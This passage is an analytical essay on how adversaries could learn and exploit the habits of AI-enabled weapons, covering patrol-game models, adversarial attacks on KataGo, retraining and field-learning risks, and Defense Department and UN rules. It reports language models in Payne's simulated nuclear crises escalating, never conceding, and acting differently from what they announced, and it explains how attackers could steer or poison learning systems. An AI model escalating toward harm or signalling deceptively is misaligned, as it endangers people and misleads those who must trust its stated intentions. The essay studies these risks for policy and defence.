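Using many different designs makes observation harder. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes Project Agincourt, an initiative to adopt autonomous and robotic systems faster. The project would let regional commanders choose their own combinations of systems instead of using one uniform set. An adversary would then see each design less often, but testers would have more designs to check.

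This premise is easiest to satisfy in cyber defence. Attackers can probe the same security product at many organisations or buy a copy, and a failed attempt usually does them little harm. Armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan and Iran, but they publish little about how often a given system faces the same opponent.

Simulations give some evidence about learning from short contests. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between pairs drawn from three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both models chose at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored them on a scale, hidden from the models, that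 ended at 1,000.

In the games without a deadline, which lasted 21.6 turns on average, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. So language models can learn to predict an opponent fairly accurately within a few dozen turns. However, these models knew the list of possible actions and saw the opponent's announcements, which makes prediction much easier than in a real conflict.

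### How long a pattern lasts

If the operator changes the patrol's habits every 30 nights, an observer who needs 36 nights to discover them will usually be too late. If the operator changes them every 100 nights, the observer has an average of 64 nights left to use the discovery.

An update helps only if it removes the habit in question, and repairs to KataGo left similar faults in place. Language models may also keep their habits from one version to the next. Payne cites his earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly reduced their payoffs. Payne sees clear parallels between that behavior and the behavior of the newer models he tested.

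But a habit can also disappear just when an opponent relies on it. These are the models' wins and losses in Payne's games against each other:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every time. The median of its highest escalation score per game rose from 175 to 900 when there was a deadline. In one game, after GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, Gemini forecast a conventional attack, citing the gap between GPT-5.2's announcements and its actions. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accident mechanism turned into all-out nuclear war.

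This is the "get-taught-and-exploited problem" from poker, although it can arise without anyone planning it. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as using its reputation as a weapon, but the model's actions would look the same if it had only reacted to the approaching deadline. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two. Still, an adversary that studies a system in peacetime or in minor clashes should be wary of assuming that the system will behave the same way in a major conflict.

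### Finding a response worth its cost

In the patrol game, the response to the habit is obvious. In Go, finding an effective response took a great deal of computation, but people could then use it without a computer. The strange position that made the simulated robots fall over would have been hard to guess from watching them win.

Some predictable behaviour has no good counter. A patrol that always searches the whole strait is predictable, but knowing this doesn't help an intruder. Where a counter does exist, a real force needs the right equipment in the right place to use it, whereas a Go program's opponent can place a stone on nearly any empty point.

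Adversaries can also misuse accurate information. In another of Payne's deadline games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but still forecast only a nuclear threat. The game ended in all-out nuclear war.

Even a response that usually works may not be worth trying. Suppose getting through is worth 1 to the intruder and being caught costs $L$. Against a patrol with the 70–30 habit, the intruder's average payoff from crossing in the south is

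$$0.7-0.3L,$$

which is positive only if $L$ is below about 2.3. Against an even mix, $L$ would have to be below 1. An adversary might therefore risk a cheap unmanned boat on this information but not a submarine with a crew. KataGo's attackers could lose thousands of practice games at no cost beyond the computing.

A response that works against one machine may work against every copy. If 1,000 machines share a fault that an adversary can trigger, all of them might fail, whereas about ten would fail if each had an independent 1% chance of failing. The potential gain from a shared fault justifies a lot of preparation and gives the adversary a reason to keep the fault secret until a decisive moment.

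### Correcting the fault in time

Unlike the adversary, the patrol's operator can look up how often the boat went north, so a simple bias like this is easy to find and fix. A fault like KataGo's is much harder for an operator to find, because the program's estimated chance of winning usually stayed high until just before the capture.

Battlefield results may not reveal a fault quickly either. Even if the operator knew about every crossing, it would need about 36 of them for 20-to-1 evidence that intruders were succeeding 70% of the time rather than 50%. In practice, the operator may never hear about the intruders who got through.

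After finding the fault, the operator has to correct it, test the new version and install it. Under Directive 3000.09, officials must verify before fielding a system that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive also requires new tests after changes and, for some changes, new approval from senior officials. Suppose the adversary starts exploiting a fault on day 10, the operator notices on day 14, and retraining, testing and installation take another 16 days, ten of them for testing. The adversary then has 20 days to exploit the fault. Cutting testing to two days would reduce this to 12 days but increase the risk of introducing a new fault.

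In the war in Ukraine, each side has repeatedly and quickly changed its drones and jamming equipment in response to the other. This supports the premise that adversaries find effective responses, but it also shows that operators can correct their systems. Most of this adaptation has involved radio links and hardware, not behavior learned in training, so it is only an analogy for the exploitation that the five premises describe.

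Quick correction does not help if a single success by the adversary decides the outcome. In one of Payne's games, Claude held a commanding lead with one of twelve turns left and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

The argument is therefore strongest for cheap, numerous systems that run the same software and often face the same adversary. It is weaker for rare, expensive systems, unless the adversary gets a copy or needs to succeed only once.

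### Three ways of fielding a system

The risk also depends on whether and when the system learns. Operators can freeze it after training, retrain it between missions or let it learn in the field.

| Way of fielding | What an adversary can exploit | What learning can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Any fault in the current version, until the operator replaces it | Nothing, but test results remain valid |
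| Retrained between missions | Faults in the current version, and the data used to train the next | Repeated faults that show up in mission data |
| Learning in the field | The learning rule itself, by steering it or teaching it false habits | Sudden changes, such as new weather or tactics |

In the patrol game, a poorly designed learning algorithm can do worse than no learning at all. The frozen patrol lets 70% of informed intruders through. Suppose the operator instead retrains it every 30 nights to search whichever side intruders used more often in the previous period. Intruders who know this can alternate, crossing in the south for 30 nights and then in the north for 30. After the first period, the patrol always searches the wrong side, and every intruder gets through.

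Learning in the field can fail in the same way, but faster. If the patrol searches the side where the last intruder crossed, intruders can evade it by alternating sides.

Multiplicative weights avoids this problem, but its guarantee is weak over short periods. By the bound given earlier, intruders succeed at most 67% of the time over 100 nights and 52% over 10,000. The bound for 100 nights is barely better than the frozen patrol's 70%, and the system may not survive for 10,000. A patrol that mixed evenly from the first night would hold intruders to 50% without learning anything. However, it would gain nothing from an intruder's bad habits. Designers can also find the right mix only if they know what each outcome is worth.

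The evidence for these risks varies in strength. Experiments in Go and with simulated robots show that attackers can find faults in frozen systems. For systems that learn in the field, the evidence consists of proofs about mean-based algorithms and experiments in which some learning agents steered others in small games. The claim that an adversary would feed false experience into a military retraining programme rests on analogy. It is plausible because the adversary's behaviour is part of the data, but people can inspect that data before using it.

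Retraining also complicates testing. A US Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on evaluating AI systems warns that their configurations normally change fast, which makes it hard to generalise from particular tests. If a test takes ten days and a new version comes into use every week, each version is replaced before its test is finished.

Language models again fall between fixed systems and systems that learn. An operator could freeze a model's parameters and still field a system that adapts during a mission. The models in Payne's games adapted during play by using a record of the opponent's past actions.

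### Allies that learn separately

Suppose two allied patrols now guard the strait. If they agree that one will take the north and the other the south, they catch every intruder. If each independently chooses a side at random, they search the same side half the time. The intruder is on the other side in half of those cases, so 25% of intruders get through.

Separate learning can make this much worse. If both patrols move to the side where the last intruder crossed, they always move together, and an intruder who alternates sides gets through every time. In Collina and colleagues' work, the learners that could be manipulated jointly also reacted to the same history without coordinating.

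Experiments with games show that systems trained separately can fail to cooperate. Two versions of the Diplomacy program DORA each did badly when playing among copies of the other, and some of MacQueen's players had learned opposite signals. Allied weapons might have the same trouble, though this is an inference from games. Project Agincourt favors different systems in different regions, which could make such mismatches more common if forces from several regions had to fight together.

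Training allied systems together would reduce the problem, but they might then share the same faults. The partners could also agree on fixed areas of responsibility, which is simple and easy to test but gives the adversary another pattern to observe.

### A third party that provokes two others

A third party may gain from a fight between two others. Suppose two sides each decide whether to hold their fire or strike:

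| | Side 2 holds | Side 2 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 holds | 0, 0 | −15, −2 |
| Side 1 strikes | −2, −15 | −10, −10 |

Both sides want peace, but each would rather strike than wait for an attack. If side 1 thinks side 2 will strike with probability $p$, holding gives it $-15p$ on average and striking gives it $-2-8p$. Striking is better when $p$ is above 2/7, or about 29%.

Side 1 normally puts the chance of an attack at 5%. Then one of its ships suffers an unexplained incident. Suppose side 1's system assumes that such incidents come before 90% of attacks but occur only 10% of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack is now

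$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1}=0.32,$$

which is enough to make side 1 strike. A third party that staged the incident would have started a war between two sides that both wanted to avoid one.

If side 1 allowed for this, it might assume that incidents occur 20% of the time even when no attack is coming. The same calculation would then give 19%, and side 1 would hold its fire. The danger comes from treating the conflict as a two-player game, as zero-sum planning tools do, because every hostile act must then come from the other player.

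The case for this risk is purely theoretical. Payne's crises had only two sides, although accidents in them created a similar ambiguity. When an accident replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, only that side knew. Adding a third player who benefits from the other two's losses would test the risk more directly.

### Escalation between systems that react to each other

Two systems can also escalate without outside help. Suppose each responds to the other's last action with one that is 10% stronger. After both have responded once, the level of force is 21% higher, and after ten such exchanges it is 6.7 times as high. If each response were 10% weaker instead, the level would fall to about an eighth of where it started. Systems intended to match each other exactly would still escalate if their sensors overestimated every action by 10%.

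The usual analogy is with financial markets. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour, while automated traders reacted to each other's sales. Exchanges can halt trading and sometimes cancel transactions, but opposing armed forces have no shared authority that can stop both sides, and the damage from an explosion can't be reversed.

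Payne's crisis simulations with language models provide some direct evidence. At least one side threatened or signalled nuclear use in every game, and both sides did in 95% of games. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them. The mildest action they took, returning to the starting position, made up 6.9% of their choices.

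Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through the accident mechanism.

Earlier work suggests the same. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, which found that several models tended to escalate. It also quotes Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who compared models with national security experts and reported that the models "can be more aggressive". Payne states this result more strongly, describing the models as significantly more aggressive than people. Lamparth and colleagues also found that changing the scenario greatly affected the models' responses.

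These experiments tested particular models in particular simulated crises, and a deployed system may behave differently. Payne's design gave one of the two states a risk-tolerant leader. Every game also had a winner, so a state could use nuclear weapons and still come out ahead. Such a contest may encourage escalation, like a planner that scores only the difference between two sides. A simulation in which both sides could lose would be a fairer test, and so would having humans play the same scenarios.

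### Remedies and their costs

Randomising is the most direct protection against prediction. In the patrol game, an even mix makes it pointless to study past nights. But the system must follow the intended probabilities, which the language models in Foster's tests often failed to do. Designers must also accept that the system will sometimes take an action that looks worse at the time.

Random behaviour is harder to test. Ten successive choices between two options produce 1,024 possible sequences. Designers can limit the difficulty by letting the system choose at random only among actions that people have already approved as lawful and safe. The operator then knows every action the system might take, while the adversary still can't predict which one it will choose. Randomising doesn't remove the danger in a crisis where both sides can lose, because a side that escalates one time in five will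 sometimes do so at the worst moment.

Operators can also limit what a system learns in the field. Suppose the patrol starts by searching each side half the time and may never search either side more than 60% of the time. Then intruders can't get through more than 60% of the time, whatever false habits they show it. But the patrol also gains less from real habits, because it would catch at most 60% of intruders who always cross in the south, while an unrestricted learner could eventually catch nearly all of them. Another option is to let a system adjust its sensors and navigation but not its choice of targets.

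Developers can train their own adversaries to look for faults before an enemy does. If such an adversary loses every one of 300 independent trials, the system's failure rate against it is probably below 1%, but a different adversary might still win every time. Finding attacks can also take far more computation than learning to defend against them, as it did in the nine-round Go experiment. Simulated attacks can only find faults that the simulation reproduces, and the developer has to keep successful attacks secret.

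Requiring a human decision at set points gives people time to notice that something has gone wrong. If two systems raise the level of force by 21% with each exchange, a review after every two exchanges lets people catch the escalation at 1.5 times the original level. After ten exchanges, it would reach 6.7 times. But some attacks leave only seconds to respond, and a side that waits for approval may lose. Reviewers who see the same misleading data as the machine may make the same mistake, and people often accept a machine's recommendation too readily.

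Where the decision points come matters more than how many there are. A commander who approves each of fifty routine shots may stop thinking about them. One who has to approve any move to a new area, a new type of target or a higher level of force can prevent the most serious errors. Decision points also create a pattern from which an adversary may learn when a system has to stop and wait.

### Rules for systems that change after deployment

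Directive 3000.09 requires tests to show that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Tests must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the system's algorithms with new data. According to Paul Scharre (2023) of the think tank CNAS, the 2023 version responded to the spread of deep learning by adding a requirement that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technology.

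The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or the expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles can be exempt from senior review, but they still need tests. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber capabilities.

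The directive has no clause specifically about learning in the field. It requires appropriate tests of further changes after a weapon's initial operational testing, so its effect on learning depends largely on what counts as a change. On a strict reading, the requirement would nearly rule out learning during a mission, because testers can't check each adjustment before it takes effect. On a looser reading, the learning rule is part of what officials approved, and its adjustments aren't changes to the system. A weapon could then become very different from the version that passed its tests through adjustments each too small to trigger a review.

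The 2023 directive may soon change. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

The UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have addressed learning more explicitly. A group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has drafted elements of a possible agreement. Under the group's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that a system can't significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". States should also review later modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects and engages targets.

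Under this draft, states could still retrain weapons between missions, as long as they reviewed significant changes. During a mission, a weapon could probably learn to navigate better but not to redefine its targets. States could disagree about what "significantly" means, and about whether "machine learning" covers a language model that changes its behaviour by reading a record of the mission, without any retraining. States would also be asked to limit the duration, area and number of engagements, which would reduce how much an adversary can observe and how long a fault can do damage.

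Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported before the March 2026 session that some participants wanted to strengthen the draft by restoring earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), a later draft included an assurance that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. According to the United Nations transcript of a session shortly before, Turkey stated that it understood paragraph 36D to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. The more broadly a commander defines those parameters, the more a system can change its behaviour without exceeding them.

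In November 2026, the convention's members agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, and the expert group will recommend what legal form it should take. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference used "develop" instead.

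The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the committee called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and for restrictions on all others. A weapon that revises its targeting rules during a mission would be hard to defend under such a ban, because its operators couldn't know in advance what it would attack. A weapon that chooses at random between two approved routes might be acceptable, since its operators could foresee the effects of both.
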